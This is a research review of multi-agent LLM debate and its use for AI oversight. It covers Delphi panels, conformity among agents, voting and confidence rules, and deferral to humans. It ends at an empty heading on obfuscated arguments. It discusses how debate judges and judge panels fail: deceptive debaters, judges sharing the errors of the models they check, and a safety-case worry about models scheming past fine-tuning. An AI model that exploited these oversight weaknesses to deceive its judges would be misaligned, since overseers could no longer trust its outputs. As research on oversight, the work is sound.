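A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried using a panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini instances with 40 expert roles to estimate how likely each step of such an argument is to hold. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten points.

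The panel first answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. This doesn't show that feedback helped, because the panel's first round was not scored separately. The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about a safety case were to be justified. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%.

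Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar results, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Barrett and colleagues count this as a strength because human assessments vary so much. But ten panels of one small model would also repeat any error the model tends to make, and a developer could easily mistake a stable 19% for a well-founded estimate.

Their rule for combining estimates weights each expert in inverse proportion to how much its answers varied between rounds. An expert that says 60%, 62% and 60% gets 20 times the weight of one that starts at 60%, notices a flaw and says 20% from then on. The rule thus builds in Dalkey's assumption about holdouts. It improves the combined answer when the holdouts are right, but when most of the panel shares a mistake, it gives little weight to the one member that corrected itself.

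### Whether anonymity matters to a model

In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) argue that the bandwagon effect is negligible in a panel of models because no participant has a stronger personality than another. They didn't test this, and the evidence on conformity is against it. Hu and Qu's experiment showed that models can follow a crowd without knowing who is in it.

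Ordinary debate prompts are already nearly anonymous, since they usually call the peers "other agents". Anonymity should matter more when a prompt includes peers' titles or track records, or states that votes will be public, because each of these details changes how much models follow their peers.

The broadest comparison of procedures comes from Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*. Their framework, RIVER, breaks agents' statements into single claims and tracks which ones spread and which disappear. Five GPT-4o-mini agents discussed 40 short news items, using open discussion or one of four structured methods:

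- In Delphi, a moderator compiles anonymous feedback and the agents revise privately.
- Policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, sets out the opposing positions and the reasons for each, and doesn't aim at agreement.
- In a nominal group, members first write down ideas alone, then share and discuss them, and finally each makes a private judgement.
- In brainwriting, each member receives one other member's text, adds to it and passes it on.

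Jiang and colleagues ran each structured method in a plain version and in a full version with extra instructions. In full Delphi, for instance, agents had to cover minority views and not assume a claim was true because it appeared often. The table shows the extent to which the agents made the same claims with the same attitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much of the original news item their statements kept on average.

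| Method | Agreement before any exchange | Agreement after three exchanges | News content kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open discussion | 0.22 | 0.50 | 71% |
| Delphi, plain | 0.38 | 0.62 | 75% |
| Delphi, full | 0.26 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Policy Delphi, plain | 0.36 | 0.60 | 68% |
| Policy Delphi, full | 0.25 | 0.39 | 55% |
| Nominal group, plain | 0.35 | 0.66 | 77% |
| Nominal group, full | 0.24 | 0.45 | 51% |
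| Brainwriting, plain | 0.36 | 0.29 | 75% |
| Brainwriting, full | 0.25 | 0.16 | 69% |

All four structured methods are anonymous, but agreement rises when every agent reads everyone's ideas and falls when each agent reads only one other text. In plain Delphi it rises by 0.24, about as much as in open discussion (0.28), so anonymity by itself doesn't appear to slow convergence among these agents. Convergence depends far more on what the agents read and what they are instructed to do with it.

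The full Delphi instructions almost stopped agreement from growing, but the agents also retained less of the news item. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new points and differing views crowd out the original facts when space is short. The agents wrote a single paragraph each time and didn't see the news item again after their first statement, so a designer could probably avoid much of this loss by keeping the item in the prompt.

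These are measures of agreement and memory. The discussions had no right answers, so they can't show which method would have lost one.

### Numbers or reasons

In the RAND experiments, Dalkey had one group write reasons for outlying answers and read a summary of them, while a control group saw only the medians and quartiles. The group that shared reasons improved no more than the control group. Accuracy did rise significantly when Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the usual statistics.

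In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, people who read their peers' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but when they did change them, the new forecasts tended to be better. We would expect this if reasons help people judge whether a peer's answer deserves weight.

GPT-4o seems to respond differently from people. In Hao and colleagues' study, an agent that alone held the right answer was more likely to abandon it after reading its peers' reasons. Perhaps a fluent argument persuades a model whether or not it is sound, while people read less carefully and are more stubborn. The tasks also differ a lot, and nobody has yet given people and models the same questions with the same kinds of feedback.

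Sharing reasons also helps only if they include the steps that produced the answer. The four Opus personas that started from $165,000 did the multiplication in their private reasoning but left it out of the rationales they submitted, where they wrote vaguely of "modest increases". The mediator therefore had nothing to pass on that could have exposed the disagreement. One of the GPT-5.1 personas wrote out its arithmetic, which may be how that panel's outlier worked out what the others were doing.

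Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to make clear that it meant the average ransom among victims who pay. With the new wording, all ten personas gave estimates within 6% of $550,000 for the least capable AI before receiving any feedback.

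## Voting, stopping and refusing: rules that keep right answers

Lorenz and Fritz could reword their question because they knew where the panel had gone wrong. Designers usually don't know that in advance, so they need a general rule for turning the agents' answers into a decision. The simplest rule is to ask every agent once, count the answers and skip the discussion.

### Voting on the round 0 answers

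A round 0 vote can't produce a new answer, right or wrong, and no agent can be talked out of a right one. The right answer loses only if some other answer has at least as many votes. Voting is also much more accurate than a single agent. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B solved 81% of the arithmetic problems and a vote among five copies solved 99%.

A vote among independent copies of a model provably becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the model gives the right answer more often than any other. The proof's main bound is of little use for small groups. With four options and a 20-point lead for the right answer, it applies only above 100 agents. If the model's most common answer is wrong, extra votes make the group more certain to be wrong.

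Whether voting or debate scores higher can also depend on how a program extracts the agents' answers. On school maths problems, Choi and colleagues told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, and voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from right answers that the program missed.

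With three GPT-4 agents, the choice between debate and voting hardly mattered. After three rounds, debate scored 1.3 points lower than the vote on arithmetic, 0.3 lower on sentence completion and 0.6 higher on common-sense questions.

### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate might add nothing. They model each agent's opinion as an urn of balls labelled with the possible answers. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then adds a matching ball for every answer it sees, including its own.

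Suppose three identical agents each start with three balls for the right answer, A, and one each for B and C, so each has a 60% chance of answering A. After they have read one another's answers, all three urns hold eight balls:

| Agents that answered A | Chance of this | A's share of each urn afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

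The shares in the last column, weighted by their chances, average exactly 60%. Some debates move towards A and others away from it, but the expected share doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The theorem requires a symmetry condition, which is that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers also meets it, so in this theory a reflection control is neutral too. The condition can fail if agents are arranged in a line and read only their neighbours. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the three agents' beliefs in the right answer are 50%, 40% and 25% after one exchange. The middle agent's 40% is slightly above the average of 38%, so its belief should fall a little in the next round.

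The theorem is about the average agent, so a group's vote can still get worse. In the urn example, the chance that at least two of the three agents are right falls from 64.8% in round 0 to 64.2% after one exchange. The agents now share the same evidence and are wrong together more often, so the vote combines fewer independent judgments.

New answers also become less likely in this model. If nobody draws C in round 0, C's share falls from 20% to 12.5%, because the agents add balls only for other answers.

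Choi and colleagues describe their agents' average accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, which would support the theory. That holds on several tests but not all. Qwen agents scored 79.0% on sentence completion in the first recorded round and 78.7% in the fifth, but on formal logic they fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic they averaged 54.0% in the first recorded round, compared with 81.4% for a single agent. The record seems to start after the first exchange and so to leave out a large early loss. Choi and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), which may have cut off some longer debate responses before the answer. Even so, a neutral process would not produce a 27-point drop.

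### The case for debate over the vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present a rival theorem that debate is more accurate than the round 0 vote under certain assumptions. They build on Estornell and Liu's theory, in which each peer's response multiplies the weight of the concepts that fit it. They assume that the right concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does, that the question fits the right concept best, and that agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed. They also assume a "seed", at least one round 0 response that fits the right concept better than any wrong one.

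Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible, because debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and helps when at least one agent starts with a correct answer.

The theorems differ in whether they assume that right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Hu and colleagues let a right response move its readers more than a wrong one does, whereas in the urn model a ball for A, the right answer, counts exactly as much as a ball for B. Right answers are common in the urn model too. In the example, at least one of the three agents answers A in 93.6% of debates.

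A seed alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 2 to 1 for the right reading of a question, and two responses are each twice as likely under that reading. The odds rise to 8 to 1. If a third response is 20 times as likely under a mistaken reading, the odds fall to 8 to 20, and the agent gives up an answer that would have won the vote by two to one. The listed assumptions allow this. Hu and colleagues also concede that the independence assumption may fail when agents copy or refer to one another, which makes it awkward for a theory of debate.

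In their experiments, seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, lost in six and tied in one. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. Gemini-2.0-Flash gained on all six tests, by up to 4.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The effect of debate seems to depend on the model. A stronger model may be better at recognising a right argument, and Hao and colleagues found GPT-4o slightly more likely to adopt right answers than to abandon them.

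### How much comes from thinking again

Wang and colleagues tested debate in groups that combined Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Three exchanges raised the vote's accuracy from 79.4% in round 0 to 83.7%, averaged over eight MMLU-Pro subjects.

But DeepSeek-R1 reached 82.7% by reviewing its own answers for the same number of rounds, without seeing any peer's. In engineering, its score rose from 58.4% to 78.3% this way, two points short of the whole group's score after debate. This also counts against the urn model, in which an agent learns nothing from rereading its own answer, because a real language model can redo the calculation.

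Wang and colleagues don't report the fairest comparison, a vote among the three models after each has reflected alone. Hao and colleagues ran that comparison with GPT-4o. Debate and reflection tied, and debate with full reasoning used 57% more tokens. Reflection followed by a vote is therefore a serious alternative to debate. It can still produce new right answers, and no agent can lead another to a wrong one, although an agent can abandon a right answer while reflecting.

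### Weighting answers

If agents are equally likely to be swayed by right and wrong answers, a designer can try to give the right ones more influence. Choi and colleagues tested how much this could help by using the answer key, which a real system would not have. Once an agent gave the right answer, their program fixed that agent's answer for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, this raised the average score from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. The 82.9% is somewhat inflated, because an agent that only guesses gets a new chance in every round and keeps its first correct guess.

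Two versions use the majority's answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the last majority. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. They scored 75.2% and 75.8%, much better than ordinary debate but still slightly below majority voting itself.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence instead. Each agent rates how sure it is from 0 to 10, and in the paper's version of the urn model, a confident answer adds more to the urn than a hesitant one. The paper proves that belief in the right answer then rises on average, if confident answers are more often right.

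The urn example shows how much depends on that condition. If right answers add 0.8 of a ball and wrong ones 0.5, A's expected share rises from 60% to about 63% in one exchange. If the agents are more confident when wrong, and the weights are reversed, the share falls to 57%.

Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence accurately and to take their peers' confidence into account. The trained groups beat a vote on nearly every test. Qwen's gains on school maths and common-sense questions were only 0.2 points, but Llama gained 6.2 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test that wasn't in the training data. The paper doesn't report a vote among the trained models, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the exchange of confidence.

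Another method changes which answers enter the debate. A program collects ten answers and picks the five that differ most. At least one of five Qwen agents was right on 79.2% of questions with random selection and on 91.0% with diverse selection. The rise is surprisingly large, since the average number of different answers only went from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures are right, about three quarters of the additional different answers were correct.

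This selection brings some answers that would otherwise have first appeared during the debate into round 0, where a program can record them. But it also discards repeated answers, and repetition is what makes a vote reliable.

### Overturning a majority

Some debates end with one agent still disagreeing with the rest. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. The debate ended two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them. Majority vote scored 74.3% overall. A rule that sided with the lone agent on only those 175 questions would have scored 84.3%.

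To approach that ceiling, the researchers trained a set of decision trees to predict from the debate log whether the minority was right. The 22 inputs include how many agents changed sides, whether the minority kept its position throughout, and whether it brought new arguments. The program overturns the majority only if the predicted chance is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each test to get the largest net gain while keeping at least 95% of correct majorities.

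Of the reversals that changed whether a decision was correct, 81.2% turned a wrong decision into a right one. The net gain was positive on all six tests, but the threshold was chosen to maximise that gain, so a negative result was unlikely. A language model that read the same logs and judged them itself did more harm than good.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to their classifier not being a language model, so it doesn't share the debaters' blind spots. But it is only partly independent of language models, since eight of its 22 inputs are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments. Its advantage more likely comes from having learned from examples when reversing an answer improves the result. It still never overturns a unanimous answer, so it can't help once the lone agent gives in.

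Another option is to score answers from every round of the debate instead of counting only the last. Free-MAD, a method from 2025, uses a program to do this and doesn't require agents to reach consensus. This could recover a right answer that an agent held and then dropped. It might not have worked on Du and colleagues' factory problem, because a simple tally of all rounds gives 3.6 two votes and the right answer, 18, only one. To select 18, the program would have to penalise agents heavily for adopting a peer's answer, which would also count against a right answer that spreads because it is convincing.

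The best rule may depend on the task. Lars Kaesberg and colleagues found in 2025 that voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus did better on knowledge tasks. Perhaps agents working independently on a calculation make different mistakes, so the right answer can still get the most votes, while agents are more likely to get a doubtful fact right if several of them check it.

### When to stop, and whether to start

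Extra rounds seem to produce more agreement than accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' groups, the first exchange produced about four fifths of the total gain over the round 0 vote. Over the later rounds, the average score rose by less than a point, while the number of disputed questions that had reached a wrong consensus grew from 278 to 469.

Hu and colleagues end a debate when the spread of right answers across the groups has barely changed for two consecutive rounds. Debates usually stopped after four to seven rounds, which lowered accuracy by about one point at most. This rule saves computation, but it doesn't protect right answers. On JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge responses, most groups of seven agents were either all right or all wrong after two exchanges, and both outcomes are stable. Measuring the spread also requires questions with known answers.

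Yoa and colleagues propose skipping most debates. One agent, the leader, answers alone, and a program checks how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The leader gets input from other agents only if these probabilities suggest low confidence. The other agents are added one at a time, starting with a critic. This method uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

If a leader starts a debate only when it is unsure, the gain in accuracy is provably at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often a peer then has a correct seed, and how much the leader's accuracy rises when it reads that seed. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is at least three points. But the proof assumes that a debate without a correct seed does no harm on average, and many of the experiments on conformity suggest otherwise. The leader also gets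 no second opinion when it is confident and wrong.

The table compares what these rules do with right and new answers.

| Rule | Right answer from round 0 | New wrong answer | New right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote in round 0 | safe if it leads the vote | impossible | impossible |
| Reflect alone, then vote | safe from peers, but its holder may still drop it | possible | possible |
| Keep majority answers during debate | safe if it has a majority | less likely | less likely |
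| Weight by confidence | safer if its holder is rightly confident | more likely if agents are confidently wrong | can win if its holder is confident |
| Overturn some majorities | recoverable while one agent still holds it | can lose to a right holdout | could be overturned by mistake |
| Score the whole debate | recoverable after every agent has dropped it | at a disadvantage because it comes late | at the same disadvantage |
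| Debate only when the leader is unsure | safe if the leader is sure of it | only in the debates that take place | only in the debates that take place |

Every rule in the table that blocks new wrong answers also holds back new right ones, unless it uses other evidence to tell them apart. A round 0 vote loses few of the right answers that debate would add on multiple-choice questions, where groups rarely reach new answers, but it would lose almost all of them on hidden profiles.

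### Refusing to act on agreement

A system can also decline to answer. Wang and colleagues let their groups debate as usual, then used conformal prediction to decide whether to accept the result or pass the question to a person.

Each agent gives a probability for every option, and a program averages them. Before using the system, the researchers run it on, say, 99 questions with known answers and record the average probability given to the right option on each. They sort those probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 95th as the cut-off. For a new question, the program keeps every option whose average probability reaches the cut-off. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the question.

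If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the program will keep its right option at least 95% of the time. That option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list, and the program keeps it if it comes in the first 95. This holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate. But the 95% is an average over questions, so it isn't guaranteed for each subject within a mixed set, or for the questions on which the agents agree.

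Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to set a separate cut-off for each of the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, then tested the system on the other 4,158. Of the 1,963 disputed questions, 469 ended in wrong consensus. The agents had agreed on a wrong answer from the start on another 117, for a total of 586.

Agents that agreed in round 0 ended in wrong consensus about 5% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for agents that agreed only after a dispute. The disputed questions were no doubt harder, but a designer only has to record the round 0 answers to see when a consensus is more likely to be wrong.

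The conformal rule withheld 480 of the 586 wrong agreements (81.9%), but also about 1,095 of the 3,434 right ones (31.9%). A person would therefore have to review more than two right answers for every wrong one caught. Among the unanimous answers that the rule let through, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

The total hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Wrong consensus | Flagged | Right consensus | Withheld |
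| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| Psychology | 68 | 91.2% | 323 | 43.3% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 335 | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 494 | 18.8% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Economics | 50 | 62.0% | 362 | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |

In law, the rule caught nearly every error because it withheld nearly every answer. The group had given some right answers so little probability that the cut-off fell to 0.3%, and on average almost seven of the ten options stayed above it. In mathematics, the debates were right so often that the cut-off could be 26%, and the rule let through 31 of the 35 wrong agreements. The rule worked best in chemistry and physics, where it flagged most errors and withheld few right answers.

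A much simpler rule, acting only when the group's top option has at least 95% probability, did about as well. It withheld 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal rule caught about 15 more errors but withheld about 175 more right answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple thresholds are competitive, but their method adds the guarantee and a list of options for the person who takes over.

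Debate can make that list less useful. When Wang and colleagues raised the target from 95% to 99%, the average number of chemistry options left on the list was 7.1 in round 0 and 8.3 after debate. Debate had made the agents more confident overall, including on questions they got wrong, so the cut-off had to fall almost to zero to keep the right answers.

Unlike a round 0 vote, the rule treats new and original answers alike, so it can flag a wrong consensus of either kind and leaves a new right answer available if the group gives it enough probability. But it needs a fixed list of options. When agents can write any number, somebody first has to assemble the candidates, and if they come only from the agents' own answers, the list will omit any right answer that no agent has given.

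## What this means for debate as a way to oversee AI

Wang and colleagues' rule passes doubtful answers to a person, which helps only if the person can tell whether the answers are right. AI systems increasingly produce work that their users can't check, such as long programs and proofs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate for that situation.

### How judged debate works

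Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The debates serve mainly as training, and afterwards a user can take a debater's first answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of passports, and doesn't need to compare every feature of the two places. Each debater looks for an objection the other can't answer, and the debate ends when one of them has no reply.

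The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar loses to any opponent who can expose the lie, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also show how a weak judge could settle a question too large for it to check directly. Suppose Alice says there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten splits they reach a single number. The judge only has to do simple addition and check whether that number is prime. For a trillion numbers, 40 splits would be enough.

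In complexity theory, a judge working alone can check answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably much larger and includes everything a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and real judges aren't algorithms.

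### Debaters have no reason to agree

An agent that drops a right answer loses the round in judged debate, whereas cooperative debate has no such penalty and the program may stop as soon as everyone agrees. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Bob should win if Alice responds to the argument for Bali by switching to Hawaii. Training on judged debate should therefore make a debater less likely to give in to a fluent but wrong argument. Judged debate also has no group answer to converge on, so a right answer survives as long as one debater keeps defending it and the judge accepts the defence.

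For these reasons, we can't infer much about how often judged debate fails from the rates at which GPT-4o or Qwen agents abandon right answers in cooperative debate. A model that is only prompted to debate may still be too agreeable, because it hasn't been trained with a penalty for agreeing. Shared mistakes can also enter through the answers the debaters choose and through the judge.

### When nobody defends the right answer

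In many experiments, researchers give one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. Outside an experiment, they don't know the right answer, so both debaters may defend wrong ones, and a judge who has to choose between those can't be right, however good the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Two attempts at that accuracy would both be wrong on 14% of puzzles if their errors were independent, and on 37.5% if they always failed together.

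Irving and colleagues' original version lets debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, so that neither has to lie. But two copies of a model may share a misconception and give the same wrong answer, as Du and colleagues' agents did when both left an item out of the sum of socks and dishes. The judge then hears no objection. The zero-sum reward gives a debater a reason to disagree if it can see a better answer, but doesn't help if neither can.

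In Elasky and colleagues' design, one copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, accepts or disputes it, giving reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right, so the design doesn't need a second answer. The critic can help by identifying a mistake even if it can't find the correct solution, and the judge can reject a wrong solution without having a right one to replace it.

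They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution with no critic. The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
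| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic was the same model as the proposer, so a model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes when it only has to check a solution. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

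The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. This closely resembles how agents conform in cooperative debate. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize, based on only five pairings, that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge still checks the critic's claims.

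In a more cooperative format than debate, the two AI experts work through their disagreement before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the experts. With stronger judges, it did worse by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may well find an agreed answer easier to check than opposing arguments, but the format brings back the risk that the experts agree on a mistake they share.

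### How often judges abandon a right answer

The best early results came from questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues had people debate such questions in 2023, and the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without the debaters' help.

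Part of that gain came from quotations the judge would not otherwise have seen. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in which the judge and debaters had the same information, such as mathematics and coding. AI judges generally did better with debate than with consultancy, but on these tasks debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. When the AI experts could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

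None of these figures shows how many judges started with the right answer and were persuaded to abandon it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the subject in general.

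| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In debate, four of the 38 people who began right switched to the false statement, and 19 of the 54 who began wrong switched to the true one. In consultancy, 18 of the 41 people who began right gave up their answer. Consultants defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so many of those 18 probably never heard the other side. These results are strong evidence for including an opposing debater.

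Another 232 people read debates in the same way before discussing them with others, and their accuracy improved less. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Of the 157 who began with the right answer, 25 (16%) abandoned it, while 58 (35%) of the 167 who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

The contrast between people and AI judges in the paper's title partly reflects their different starting accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned a right answer in 17 of 162 cases (10%), less often than people did, and corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers (18%). It lost accuracy overall because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. At the same rates, a judge that started with 48% accuracy would have gained about four percentage points. This estimate is very rough because it relies on only 28 wrong answers, presumably on the hardest questions.

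Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already thinks. To test for it, Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Neither change was significant, and the results may reflect obedience more than bias, because a model told to play a sceptic may stay in character. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was given the same kind of instruction with the false belief.

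A judge who can give any answer may also choose one that neither debater defended. Accuracy fell when the judge had this freedom in Irving and colleagues' first experiment, where the judge was a program that identified a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the program chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the program could choose any of the ten digits and the liar won whenever the program was wrong. Some of the drop came from the liar no longer having to commit to one wrong digit.

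In a debate about words, a judge might accept one point from each side and combine them into a conclusion that neither side argued for, much as the three agents did in the drug example. Restricting the judge to the debaters' answers prevents this, but it has the same drawback as other rules against new answers.

### Panels of AI judges

Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges to reduce the effect of one judge's bias. This seems to work for people. When Carro and colleagues sorted human judges into groups of three and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Letting judges discuss their verdicts did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

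When AI judges discuss a verdict, they are having a cooperative debate, and it has the same problems as other cooperative debates. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling two to hold one general belief and the third to hold the opposite. When the panel had to agree, judges who were outvoted after the debate switched verdicts 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% on panels where most judges held the true belief.

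When the panel didn't have to agree, outvoted judges who held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who held a wrong one gave it up 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge versions from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diversity may explain less of this difference than it seems to, because judges in the mixed panels took on the false belief less fully to begin with, which would have made them easier to correct.

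Counting votes without discussion avoids this pressure, but the judges may still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The answer key may have been wrong on some of those items.

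More capable judges don't fix this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, but they shared more of their remaining errors. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, so using several companies' models added almost no independence. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent voters. Adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8, but the verdict may not be more accurate if the added judges are weaker.

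### Judges that share the debaters' errors

An error that the judge shares with the AI it oversees is worse than one that judges share among themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. The judge therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

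*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. But the researchers can't tell how much of this overlap comes from shared mistakes and how much from other causes, including disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answers counted as correct.

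Suppose a proposer gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong and its critic notices half of the errors. If the judge independently catches three of the other ten, seven wrong answers get through. If the judge misses the same errors as the debaters, all ten get through. Defenders of debate can fairly reply that without the critic, the judge would have had to catch all 20 alone. Shared errors reduce the benefit of any check in which one AI model marks another's work, including debate.

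### Obfuscated arguments

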